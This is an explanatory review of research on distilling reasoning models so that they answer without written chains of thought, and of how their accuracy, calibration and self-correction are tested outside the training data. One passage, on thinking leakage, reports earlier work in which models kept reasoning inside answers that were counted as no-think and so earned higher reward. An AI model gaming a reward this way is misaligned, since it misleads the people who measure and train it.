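# Whether models trained to skip their reasoning stay reliable outside their training data

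## What it means to train a model to answer without written reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers a question. These steps tend to improve the answer but make it slower and more expensive to produce. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the improvement without the steps by training models to answer directly, or with few steps. This often works well on questions like those in the training set, but it is much less clear how reliable the models are on other questions.

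Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training that changes how an already capable model behaves, for instance on a few thousand questions paired with the kind of answer its developers want. A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its final answer, and this text is called its reasoning trace or chain of thought.

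### What the trace costs

A model makes another pass through its network for every token it writes. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, note that waiting time, memory and energy all grow roughly in line with the length of the reasoning trace, which makes up most of a reasoning model's output. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. Switching reasoning off cut the model's average output from 2,332 tokens per question to 258 and lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 86.1%.

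The tradeoff between accuracy and response length changes on harder questions. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the larger Qwen3-8B on AIME24, the 2024 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. The model scored 63% with reasoning on, using about 11,400 tokens per problem, and 24% with reasoning off.

Both are hybrid models: one network has a thinking mode and a no-think mode, and the user picks between them with a short control phrase in the prompt. Wang and colleagues list Gemini, GPT-oss and DeepSeek V3.1 as other examples. Turning thinking off does not fully stop such models from reasoning in their written answers. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B still wrote about 4,060 tokens per AIME24 problem, against 1,730 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems,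 words like "wait" and "hmm" appeared 646 times in Qwen3-8B's no-think answers and never in the older model's. Wang and colleagues also had another language model classify the no-think answers of three Qwen3 models, and it found visible reasoning in 92 to 100% of the answers.

That last figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the judge's category covered any visible chain of reasoning, including ordinary worked steps. The thinking mode produced 83,703 of those hesitation words on MATH500, so the model does mostly stop expressing doubt when thinking is off, but it still writes out its working. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the no-think setting as a softened form of thinking, which seems about right.

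A model in no-think mode can still reason in its visible answer, which matters when training aims to improve that mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines models whose no-think scores rose after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) and attributes a large part of the rise to thinking that had moved into the answer. It also describes earlier work in which a response counted as no-think and earned a higher reward for it, even though the model kept reasoning in the answer. A higher no-think score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to do without written reasoning, unless the length and content of its answers are also reported.

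### Teachers, students and privileged context

The usual way to remove the trace is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Kalwar and colleagues trace the method to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who used it in 2015 to compress the knowledge of a large model, or of several models together, into a small one. The student can copy the teacher's finished text or match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The probabilities carry more information because they record both that the teacher favoured "350" and how much weight it gave to the alternatives.

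In self-distillation, the teacher and student are copies of the same model. Given the same prompt, they would produce identical probabilities and the student would have nothing to learn. The teacher is therefore given privileged context, which is extra information available during training that the student will not have in use. In *GATES* (2026), for example, the teacher receives a document along with the question, while the student receives only the question. In *MASS* (2026), the privileged context is a reference solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists other kinds, including feedback on earlier attempts, an instruction to be concise, and an answer chosen by majority vote over several tries.

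The reasoning trace is the obvious privileged context for training a model to answer without written reasoning. Kalwar and colleagues first let the model solve a problem in thinking mode and keep the trace if the answer is correct. A frozen copy of the model then reads the question and the trace, while a second copy, the student, reads only the question in no-think mode. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy. If training succeeds, the student behaves as though it had already done the reasoning. *EKLAV* (2026) has the same goal, but it puts the teacher's trace in the student's training text and removes it at evaluation.

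"Towards" needs a measure, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a student that gives probability $q(v)$ to each possible next token $v$, and a teacher that gives it $p(v)$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p) = \sum_{v} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}.$$

Suppose the next token can only be the right number or a wrong one. The teacher, whose input includes the trace, gives the right number a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. The student, whose input is only the question, gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two distributions match. Putting the teacher's probabilities first would changes the initial divergence from 0.51 to 0.37. Kalwar and colleagues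 put the student's first, which heavily penalises the student for giving substantial probability to tokens the teacher rates as nearly impossible. If the teacher gave the wrong number only 0.01, the initial divergence would rise to 1.61.

The divergence measures distance from the teacher, not from the truth, so a student that perfectly matches a mistaken teacher has zero divergence. When the teacher has privileged context, its probability of 0.9 depends partly on text that the student never gets. Training still pushes the student to give the same probability from the question alone, even if the student has no way to work out the answer.

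### Three outputs that share a name

Papers use "direct", "no-think", "internalized" and "compressed" for quite different outputs. Suppose a school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 58. How many pencils are left? The table shows what a model might write, with a full trace for comparison.

| Output | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Full trace | "There are 17 boxes of 24. 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so 398. Wait, 340 + 68 is 408. The school gives away 58, so 408 − 58 = 350. Check: 350 + 58 = 408, and 408 / 17 = 24. Good." Then, as a separate answer: "350" |
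| Shortened trace | "17 × 24 = 340 + 68 = 408. Minus 58 is 350. Check: 350 + 58 = 408." Then, as a separate answer: "350" |
| Short worked solution | "The boxes hold 17 × 24 = 408 pencils. After giving away 58, the school has 408 − 58 = 350 left." |
| Bare answer | "350" |

On a problem this easy, the shortened trace and the short worked solution look nearly the same. But in a trace, the model can try an approach and abandon it before writing anything for the user, whereas a worked solution is written for the user from its first line. A shortened trace can also still be long. One of Kalwar and colleagues' trained versions of Qwen3-4B averaged about 14,700 tokens on the 2025 AIME problems, down from about 18,200.

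Those models learned from a teacher that had already read the first 30, 50 or 70% of a trace, and their own shortened traces tend to start mid-thought rather than read like summaries. On a graph-colouring task, a judge model flagged an abrupt start in at least 94% of their traces and in none of the original model's.

The bare answer differs most from the other three forms, which all include the number 408, so the model can read it back when it subtracts 58. A model that writes only "350" has to do both the multiplication and the subtraction inside the network, without writing down 408.

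In Kalwar and colleagues' results, one label covers two of these outputs. In the version they call "fully masked", the teacher reads the whole trace and the student should then produce only the solution. On GSM8K, the trained model got 91.4% right with 302 tokens per question. No grade-school answer needs 302 tokens, so those responses must contain visible working, and they are a little longer than what the model wrote in no-think mode before the training. After the same procedure on graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, the model wrote just the list of colours, about 67 tokens, and got 11.5% right. Before training, it got 29.2% right in no-think mode, where it wrote about 1,600 tokens, and 91.9% with a full trace.

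Kalwar and colleagues conclude that fully internalizing the reasoning isn't feasible for graph colouring, and they may well be right. But the contrast with GSM8K can't be put down to subject alone, because the maths model kept writing its steps and the colouring model stopped. The 91.4% was measured on short worked solutions, so it is little evidence of how well the model would do if it had to write only the answer, such as "350".

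### Where the idea came from

Current methods grew out of an attempt to avoid supplying the same prompt each time. Amanda Askell and colleagues in 2021, and Eunbi Choi and colleagues in 2022, trained models to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) generalised this under the name context distillation and applied it to step-by-step reasoning. A teacher model added numbers of up to eight digits by writing the steps on a scratchpad. Snell and colleagues kept only the final sums and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict them from the question alone. The copy's accuracy on eight-digit addition without a scratchpad rose from 0% to 94.7%, about level with the teacher's 93%, and it used an eighth as many tokens as the teacher.

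Snell and colleagues compare training a model to answer without written reasoning to learning a friend's phone number. At first you have to recall each digit as you type, but after enough repetition you can type the number without conscious thought. The analogy describes the aim of the training well, but it also illustrates the worry that the skill won't transfer, because practicing one number doesn't help you type another. Their addition model did much better than that, since it could hardly have seen every pair of eight-digit numbers, but the test sums came from the same range as the practice sums.

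A year later, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, gave the idea its other common name, implicit chain of thought, and distinguished three kinds of model. In their example, 12 × 3, a model with an explicit chain of thought writes 6 + 30 and then 36. A model with no chain of thought, trained only on questions and answers, writes just 36. A model with an implicit chain of thought also writes just 36, but its training included the intermediate steps.

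Deng and colleagues wanted to replace "horizontal" reasoning, written word by word along the text, with "vertical" reasoning, carried out through the layers of the network as it processes the question. They trained one model to predict a teacher model's internal states as it writes its steps, and fed those predictions to a student model that gives only the answer. With GPT-2 Medium, a small model even then, accuracy on five-digit by five-digit multiplication rose from 2% with no chain of thought to 96%. On GSM8K the approach reached only 22%. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) used a simpler method, deleting the written steps a little at a time. This gave answers to nine-digit multiplications 11 times faster than writing out the steps.

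The 2023 paper also used a distinction from psychology between slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking and fast, automatic "System 1" thinking. By 2024, the phrase "System 2 distillation" was in use for training a model on the final outputs of its own slower methods. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a System-1 model as one that responds without showing any intermediate process, and a System-2 model as one that writes out its reasoning. It adds that System-1 models rely on patterns from training and perform poorly when the test questions differ from the training ones. Much of that judgement rests on older systems such as image classifiers. It is a reason to test language models that learned from reasoning traces on questions unlike their training data, but it can't settle whether they fail there.

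### What might not carry over

A model trained to answer without written reasoning should be tested for accuracy on questions that are harder than its training data, structured differently, or from another subject. Kalwar and colleagues criticize earlier work on internalizing reasoning for not investigating this. That criticism is slightly unfair to Snell and colleagues, who trained a larger model to do addition directly and then tested it on one-line word problems, where its score rose from 17% to 30%. Still, those problems are only slightly different from the training data.

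Users rely on a model's calibration as well as its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. A student trained to match a teacher that has already read the solution could easily become overconfident, especially on questions it lacks the skill to answer.

In the full trace above, the model corrected itself in writing, changing 398 to 408 after the word "wait". A bare answer has no room for such a correction and a short worked solution has little, so it either happens inside the network or doesn't happen. How much this matters depends on what the written checks were doing. Kalwar and colleagues cite several studies that found no causal link between the correctness of a trace and the correctness of the answer, and they take this as a reason to think that models may not need to write the trace. Yet their own colouring model fell from 92%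 to 12% without the trace, so a trace can apparently contain false statements and still be necessary for getting answers right.

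## How reliability outside the training data is measured

"Outside the training data" here means outside the distillation set, the questions on which the student learned to skip its reasoning. The underlying model had already been trained on far more text. Kalwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems and counted the 2025 AIME as out of distribution, yet the model could already solve 61% of those AIME problems in thinking mode before this training. A good score on such questions may come entirely from ability the model had before distillation, so a test needs baselines as well as unfamiliar questions.

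### Kinds of shift

The simplest test uses harder problems of the same type. Kalwar and colleagues' training graphs had 10 points and 18 connections and needed three or four colours, while their harder graphs had 30 connections and needed six. The original model, in thinking mode, got 91.9% right on graphs like the training ones and 45.4% on the harder ones. The score of a model trained to skip its reasoning could therefore halve on the harder graphs even if skipping the reasoning didn't cause the drop.

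A test can also change the structure of the problems. In the training graphs most points had a similar number of connections, so Kalwar and colleagues also built graphs with a few heavily connected hubs. The hub graphs had 30 connections and needed six colours, like the harder ordinary graphs, so comparing the two isolates the effect of structure. The untouched model scored 62.1% on the hub graphs, better than on the harder ordinary ones, so an unfamiliar structure isn't always harder.

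It is difficult to know which structures are new to a pretrained model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned to apply two operations in sequence, one moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet and the other rotating the string by one position. They got all the answers right when the sequence was familiar, but only 0.01% when the test combined familiar operations in a new way.

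The models Zhao and colleagues tested failed on new structures even though they wrote out their steps. A direct-answer model that fails on a new structure may therefore be failing for reasons unrelated to the missing trace, and finding out requires giving the same questions to a model that still writes one. Zhao and colleagues also graded steps and answers separately. When they reversed the order of the two operations, the models got every chain of steps wrong but every answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result. Grading only the answers would have missed these errors.

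*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports better results on a similar task. Models trained on short chains of operations did well on longer ones, and they could use an operation in a nine-step chain after seeing it only on its own in training. This held when the models wrote out their steps, but without written steps, accuracy was poor whichever operation the training chains left out. Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues.

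Zhao and colleagues also offer a bound on a model's average loss on new questions:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss on one example, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The distance $\Delta$ between the training and test distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. The bound is consistent with the idea that error grows with distance, but it is almost uninformative for the shifts that matter here. Grade-school and competition problems hardly overlap, so $\Delta$ is close to 1 and the middle term is close to $2B$, twice the largest possible loss.

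Testing on a different subject is a larger shift. Kalwar and colleagues tested their maths-trained student models on graph colouring and their colouring-trained ones on maths. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, took models trained to use software tools and tested them on chemistry questions. The answer format often changes with the subject. A colouring problem requires a formatted list and a maths problem requires a number, so some failures may be due to the new format rather than the new subject.

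*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU-ProX, an exam-style benchmark in 29 languages, to test how models handle a change of language. It reports overall accuracy, which could hide a steep drop in a few languages.

### What to compare the student with

The table gives Kalwar and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B, with the average number of output tokens in brackets. The student is their fully masked version, which was trained on GSM8K and wrote short worked solutions.

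| Test set | Untouched, thinking off | Trained student | Untouched, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.1% (258) | 91.4% (302) | 94.2% (2,332) |
| MATH500 | 75.2% (1,051) | 74.1% (763) | 76.9% (5,137) |
| AIME 2025 | 18.9% (5,552) | 17.8% (1,609) | 61.1% (18,190) |

On AIME, the student scored 43 points below its teacher, the untouched model with thinking on, but no worse than the untouched model with thinking off. Over three runs of 30 problems, the student and the thinking-off model differed by one answer in 90. The training did not reduce the model's accuracy on AIME, and it cut the output by 71%. However, the accuracy gain seen on GSM8K, where training had closed about two-thirds of the gap between the two modes, did not carry over.

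MATH500 is a poor test of whether that gain transfers. Kalwar and colleagues report that their students match the teacher on MATH500, but the original model nearly matches the teacher even with thinking off. Scores with thinking on and off differ by less than two points, so the students had little to gain from the traces.

Memorised problems make the baseline with thinking off even more important. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of on-policy self-distillation, cite evidence that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory but fail on tests released after their training data ended. A model can give a memorised answer without reasoning, so leaked problems could make a direct-answer model look closer to its teacher than it is. The untouched model has memorised the same problems, which makes it a fairer comparison. Robert and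 Qader also recommend comparing results on older and newer benchmarks.

Their review calls for a further control, in which the teacher gets either random context or no privileged context. Kalwar and colleagues trained one such student, whose teacher worked in thinking mode but read only the question. On GSM8K, this student scored 93.5% with 1,061 tokens, so it was at least as accurate and as brief as the students whose teachers had read 30 to 70% of a trace. Shorter reasoning in maths is therefore weak evidence that a student has absorbed the hidden steps. On the harder ordinary graphs, however, this student scored 46.7%, compared with 79.5% for the student whose teacher had read 70% of the trace, so the privileged context mattered there.

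It also helps to train a second student on the same data by another method. Kalwar and colleagues' fully masked graph-colouring student scored only 11.5% with bare answers. A second student, trained by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, scored 88.7% with equally short outputs, so bare answers were feasible on familiar graphs. On the harder ordinary graphs, the second student scored only 11.4%, slightly below the original model with thinking off.

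The two students got different amounts of training. Fine-tuning ran for 30,000 updates of 16 examples each, at least 48 passes through a set of no more than 10,000 problems. The on-policy method ran for 200 updates of 16 questions, with eight attempts at each. The repetition in fine-tuning could itself have hurt generalization, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the method. Equal numbers of updates wouldn't be fair either, because the time per update varies by method. Robert and Qader cite a measurement of 20.6 seconds per update for on-policy self-distillation and 11.2 seconds for GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on the same hardware.

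Robert and Qader also warn that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, an effect that other researchers did not find in Llama and OLMo models. Kalwar and colleagues used only Qwen3 models, so their results need to be repeated in other model families.

The last comparison is accuracy at an equal token budget. Kalwar and colleagues calculated how many graphs of the training type each model would have solved if they had stopped it after a given number of tokens. At 4,000 tokens, the student whose teacher had read 30% of the trace solved about 80%, and the teacher in thinking mode solved fewer than half. This comparison somewhat favors the student, because the teacher gets no credit for an unfinished trace even if it could have given the right answer when interrupted. A stronger baseline would be the original model with an instruction to be brief. Zeng and colleagues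 include one, adding "Be concise." to the model's instructions.

### Counting all the output

With thinking off, the untouched model wrote 5,552 tokens per AIME problem, all of them in the answer, so a count of trace tokens alone would have been zero. Training can also shorten the trace but lengthen the answer, and the same count would then show a reduction that the longer answer offsets. A fair count therefore includes every token that the student and each baseline write. Zeng and colleagues measure length by the same rule for each compressed model and its uncompressed counterpart, and also combine accuracy and length in a normalized efficiency score.

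Average response length can also be misleading. On the hub graphs, Kalwar and colleagues' partly masked students had a median response length of about 3,000 tokens but averages above 5,000, because a minority of answers ran very long. The median is closer to what a typical user waits for, while the average determines the total number of tokens generated across a given number of responses.

A long answer may be a thorough explanation, so researchers also look at what the extra text contains. *Thinking Leakage*, an audit of models trained further in no-think mode, measures answer length, the density of words that mark reasoning, and the model's internal representations. It describes one earlier method that set no limit on length and produced no-think answers nearly as long as the thinking ones. Other methods cap the answer's length, but a short worked solution can fit under most caps, so researchers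 who want to test bare answers have to allow only the answer itself.

Reasoning also leaks into the visible answers of models that take images as well as text. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) compares 25 pairs of these models with thinking on and thinking off. Across both modes, an average of 12.75% of responses had this problem, and it was more pronounced with thinking off. The paper labels only what appears in the text, so its results can't establish how much computation a model did internally.

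When accuracy rises in no-think mode, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* recommends asking separately whether training added an ability or made an existing one easier to use. The original model's score with thinking on helps distinguish the two. If the original model could already solve the same problems that way, the trained model may have learned only when to reason.

### Measuring calibration

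To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence for each answer. They can ask the model to state one as a number, calculate one from the probabilities of its tokens, or sample several answers and see how often they agree. The three methods can give different confidences for the same answer. Zhang and colleagues use the stated number because it takes only one response and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Their models had thinking turned off but wrote out their reasoning before stating a confidence, so the results apply to worked solutions and not to answers given without reasoning.

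Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin, $\bar{c}_b$, with the share of correct answers, $\bar{y}_b$. It weights the differences by $n_b$, the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{c}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|.$$

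The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

The overconfidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, $\bar{c}-\bar{y}$. It is positive when a model is overconfident on average. For all three measures, zero is ideal.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers in distribution, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 88 are right. All of them fall in one bin, so the calibration error is |0.90 − 0.88| = 0.02, and the overconfidence gap is +0.02. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (88 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81)/100, or about 0.11.

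Suppose the model then gives 100 answers to unfamiliar questions, again all with 0.9 confidence, and only 40 are right. The calibration error and the overconfidence gap both rise to 0.50, and the Brier score rises to (40 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.81)/100 = 0.49.

Only part of that rise in the Brier score comes from overconfidence. When a model gives every answer the same confidence $c$ and has accuracy $a$, its Brier score equals $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. On the unfamiliar questions, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0.24. If the model had given every answer a confidence of 0.4, matching its accuracy, its score would still have been 0.24, more than double its score in distribution. A worse Brier score outside the training data therefore does not by itself show that calibration got worse.

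Calibration error has the opposite weakness, since it does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model had assigned 0.64 confidence to all 200 answers, its calibration error over the whole set would have been zero, because 128 of the 200 were right. Its confidence would still have been far too low on familiar questions and far too high on unfamiliar ones, which is a good reason to report the two sets separately.

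Zhang and colleagues are wrong to call expected calibration error (ECE) a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that a model optimizes, on average, only by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose a model correctly answers 88% of familiar questions and 40% of an equal number of unfamiliar ones. Its ECE would be 0, the best possible, whether it stated 0.64 confidence throughout or 0.88 on the familiar questions and 0.40 on the others. The Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, would be 0.23 in the first case and 0.17 in the second, where lower is better. The overconfidence gap is the crudest of the three measures, because too much confidence on some answers can cancel out too little on others.

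Zhang and colleagues also measure ranking as the probability that a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one. The invented model scores zero in both sets because all its confidences are tied. AUROC, a more common measure, gives half credit for ties, so the model would score 0.5, the same as random guessing. The stricter measure exposes a model whose confidence is always near certainty, but it also penalizes sensible rounding of confidence to a few levels.

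### Testing for checks

A model's self-correction rate is the share of its written errors that it fixes before its final answer. In the pencil example, changing 398 to 408 would count as one error and one correction. A model with a higher rate can still leave more errors in place. A model that makes 40 errors and fixes 30 has a rate of 75% and leaves 10 uncorrected, while a model that makes 10 and fixes 5 has a rate of 50% and leaves 5. Researchers should also count the times a model changes something correct into an error.

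One remedy is to insert the same error into every model's written reasoning and let each model continue from there. This gives every model the same opportunity to catch an error, although a model may treat an inserted error differently from one of its own. Neither inserted errors nor the model's own can be used this way when a model gives an answer without reasoning. A test can then only ask for a second attempt, which measures how well the model reviews its answer afterward, not whether it checks before answering.

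Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", are easier to measure because software can count them. The counts are best reported per thousand tokens as well as per answer, since a shorter output has less room for these words. But a model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake, or check a sum by working backwards without expressing any doubt. The counts measure a style of writing that may accompany checking, so they need to be compared with corrections and accuracy.

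Unanswerable questions test whether a model detects that it lacks the information it needs. Zeng and colleagues use the part of the FaithEval benchmark in which the accompanying text doesn't contain the answer, and measure how often the model responds that the answer is missing. A model that called every question unanswerable would score 100%, so the test also needs answerable questions. It can also miss cases where the question has an answer but the model lacks the skill to find it, which is the more likely problem when a student model trained on easy maths is tested on AIME.

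### Small test sets

AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on AIME24 and two other maths benchmarks, changing only the random seed used to sample tokens. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on the small benchmarks.

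The upper figure of 15 points looks too high for a standard deviation. If a model samples its 30 answers independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between two runs, which is how Robert and Qader describe it. Either way, a three-point gain from a single run is very weak evidence of improvement.

Averaging over repeated runs makes scores less variable, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 10 runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 16 evaluations of one model on AIME24, each averaging eight attempts per problem. The mean score across the evaluations was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

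But more runs can't make up for having so few problems. *STEPS* (2026) estimates the resulting uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the problems, repeating some and leaving out others, and recalculates the score each time. For one model that scored 77.1% on AIME24, the 95% interval ran from 62.7% to 89.4%. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's interval was less than three points wide. If researchers compare two models problem by problem on the same test, the difference between their scores is usually less uncertain than these intervals suggest, because both models face the same hard problems.

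Evaluation settings add more noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points, and that changing the hardware moved AIME24 scores by up to 8. Researchers should therefore rerun their baselines under the same conditions as the student instead of copying scores from other papers. Scores also depend on when training stops. Robert and Qader note that one self-distilled model's reported 43.9% on AIME25 was its best score during training, and that it finished at 41.1%.

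*VAR-MATH* (2025) makes more test questions from the same competitions by replacing fixed numbers in the problems with variables. It turns 24 of the AIME24 problems into 126 variants, and a memorised answer to the original problem usually doesn't help with them. Scores also vary less than on the original benchmarks. But the variants come from only 24 problems, so they provide less evidence than 126 separate problems would about how a model handles unfamiliar mathematics.

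## Training the reasoning away by imitation

The most direct way to train a model to skip its reasoning is to have a teacher model reason, delete the reasoning, and fine-tune the student on what is left. Snell and colleagues did this for eight-digit addition in 2022. Later researchers tried other tasks and varied how much of the teacher's text they kept. In all of this work the student learns to copy the teacher's text, whereas in on-policy distillation it learns from its own attempts.

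### Keeping only the answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried the idea on four slow methods with Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model that has no thinking mode. The same model served as teacher and student. All four methods are ways of prompting it:

- Rephrase and Respond has the model restate and expand the question, then answer its own version.
- System 2 Attention has it rewrite the prompt without biasing or irrelevant material before answering.
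- Branch-Solve-Merge is for judging which of two responses is better. The model lists criteria, scores the responses on each one separately, and averages the scores.
- Chain-of-thought prompting has it work through the problem step by step.

Yu and colleagues have the model run the slow method on each question, usually several times, and keep only the final answers. The questions have no answer labels, so they use agreement as a substitute for correctness. For short answers, agreement means a majority among repeated samples. If the model answered the pencil question ten times and got 350 seven times, 350 would become the training target. For the judging task, the model compares each pair of responses in both orders, and the pair stays in the training set only if the same response wins both times. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the remaining questions and answers,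 with no intermediate text.

The table gives the results, with average output tokens in brackets. The judging scores are rates of agreement with human judges.

| Slow method and task | Direct answer, before training | Slow method | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0% (27) | 44.5% (42) | 98.0% (26) |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1% (62) | 77.2% (112) | 75.7% (50) |
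| System 2 Attention, trivia with a biased prompt | 51.6% (165) | 76.0% (147) | 81.3% (56) |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, judging Open Assistant replies | 32.0% (4) | 49.1% (2,118) | 58.4% (4) |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, judging MT-bench replies | 28.1% (4) | 64.5% (2,063) | 72.4% (4) |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6% (57) | 52.8% (270) | 7.1% (18) |

On the letter task, the student scored more than twice as high as its teacher, partly because a vote over eight samples makes a better training target than a single sample. Without this filter, the student reached only 87.5%. But when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own direct answers with the same filter, its score rose from 30.0% to 69.5%, so more than half of the improvement didn't require the slow method. The same control didn't help on coin flips (54.5%), so the student did learn from the slow method on that task. Even so, the model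 scored 66.8% without any fine-tuning when the prompt reminded it that flipping means reversing, which is about half of the way to the teacher's score.

On prompts without bias, System 2 Attention lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 69.3%, while the student scored 78.6%. The test had only 50 questions, but it showed no sign that learning to ignore bias made the student worse on ordinary prompts.

The student trained to judge pairs of responses had the most impressive result. It replaced about 2,000 tokens of deliberation with a four-token verdict and agreed with people more often than its teacher did. It also contradicted itself in only 12.2% of Open Assistant pairs when the two responses swapped places, compared with 56.7% before training. That drop is unsurprising because the filter selected for this consistency. The gain in agreement with people is better evidence of improvement, since the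 filter did not select for it.

MT-bench was the only test outside the training data. The student had trained on conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection, while MT-bench covers eight domains, including writing, maths and coding. The student kept its advantage over the slow method, but the shift is fairly mild because the task is still to pick the better of two responses. The student trailed GPT-4 on reasoning, coding and extraction and beat it on writing, maths and STEM.

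### Why the grade-school mathematics failed

Distilling chain of thought failed on GSM8K. The student scored 7.1%, slightly below the model before distillation when its prompt included eight example questions with only their answers. Voting over ten samples raised chain-of-thought accuracy to 59.4% but left the student at 7.35%. The student's outputs averaged 18 tokens, enough for a sentence stating the answer but hardly enough for worked steps.

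Yu and colleagues explain the failure by saying that mathematics needs a very different kind of reasoning from the other tasks, and they leave the question of when distillation works to later research. Their account describes the failure more than it explains it. One plausible difference is that the steps of a word problem contain numbers that the next step needs, whereas a rephrased question or a cleaned-up prompt changes how the model approaches a task it can nearly do already.

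The training set had problems too. Only 56.8% of its answers were correct, and the agreement filter had removed almost nothing, leaving 7,461 of the roughly 7,470 questions in the GSM8K training set. The set was also small. In 2024 work on a different method, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which is about 600 times smaller than Llama-2-70B, to give bare answers using an enlarged GSM8K set of 378,000 questions, and it scored 13%. Yu and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about the limits of bare answers on GSM8K, and mainly shows how poorly one particular recipe worked.

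### Deleting the trace a few tokens at a time

Deng and colleagues' method, stepwise internalization, starts with a model that writes every reasoning step. It then deletes those steps gradually, fine-tuning the model further after each deletion.

The paper's example is 12 × 34. Long multiplication splits it into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, for a total of 408. The model writes every number with its digits reversed, because this makes the digits easier to predict, so its trace is "8 4 + 0 6 3" and its answer is "8 0 4". At stage 0 it learns to write both the trace and the answer. Stage 1 removes the first token from the training text, leaving "4 + 0 6 3", so the model has to produce the tens digit of 48 without having written the units digit. Each later stage removes one more token from the left. By stage 5 only the final "3" remains, and at stage 6 the model goes straight from the question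 to "8 0 4".

In symbols, let $x$ be the question, $z_1,\dots,z_m$ the tokens of the trace and $y$ the answer. After $t$ training steps, when the schedule has deleted $s(t)$ tokens, the model minimises

$$-\log P_\theta\left(y,\, z_{1+\min(s(t),m)},\dots,z_m \mid x\right), \qquad s(t)=\left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T}\right\rfloor,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in one pass through the data and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens to delete per pass. Once $s(t)$ reaches $m$, only the answer is left. For seven-digit multiplication, Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per pass from traces with a median of 148 tokens, so emptying a trace took about 19 passes.

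Training was unstable because each deletion changes the target abruptly. Two fixes helped. The first was resetting the optimizer, the part of the training program that keeps running statistics about past updates, after each deletion. The second was deleting at least one extra token about 2% of the time, which gives the model a little practice at later stages before it reaches them. Accuracy was lower without either fix, and also when the schedule deleted 16 tokens per pass or deleted from the right.

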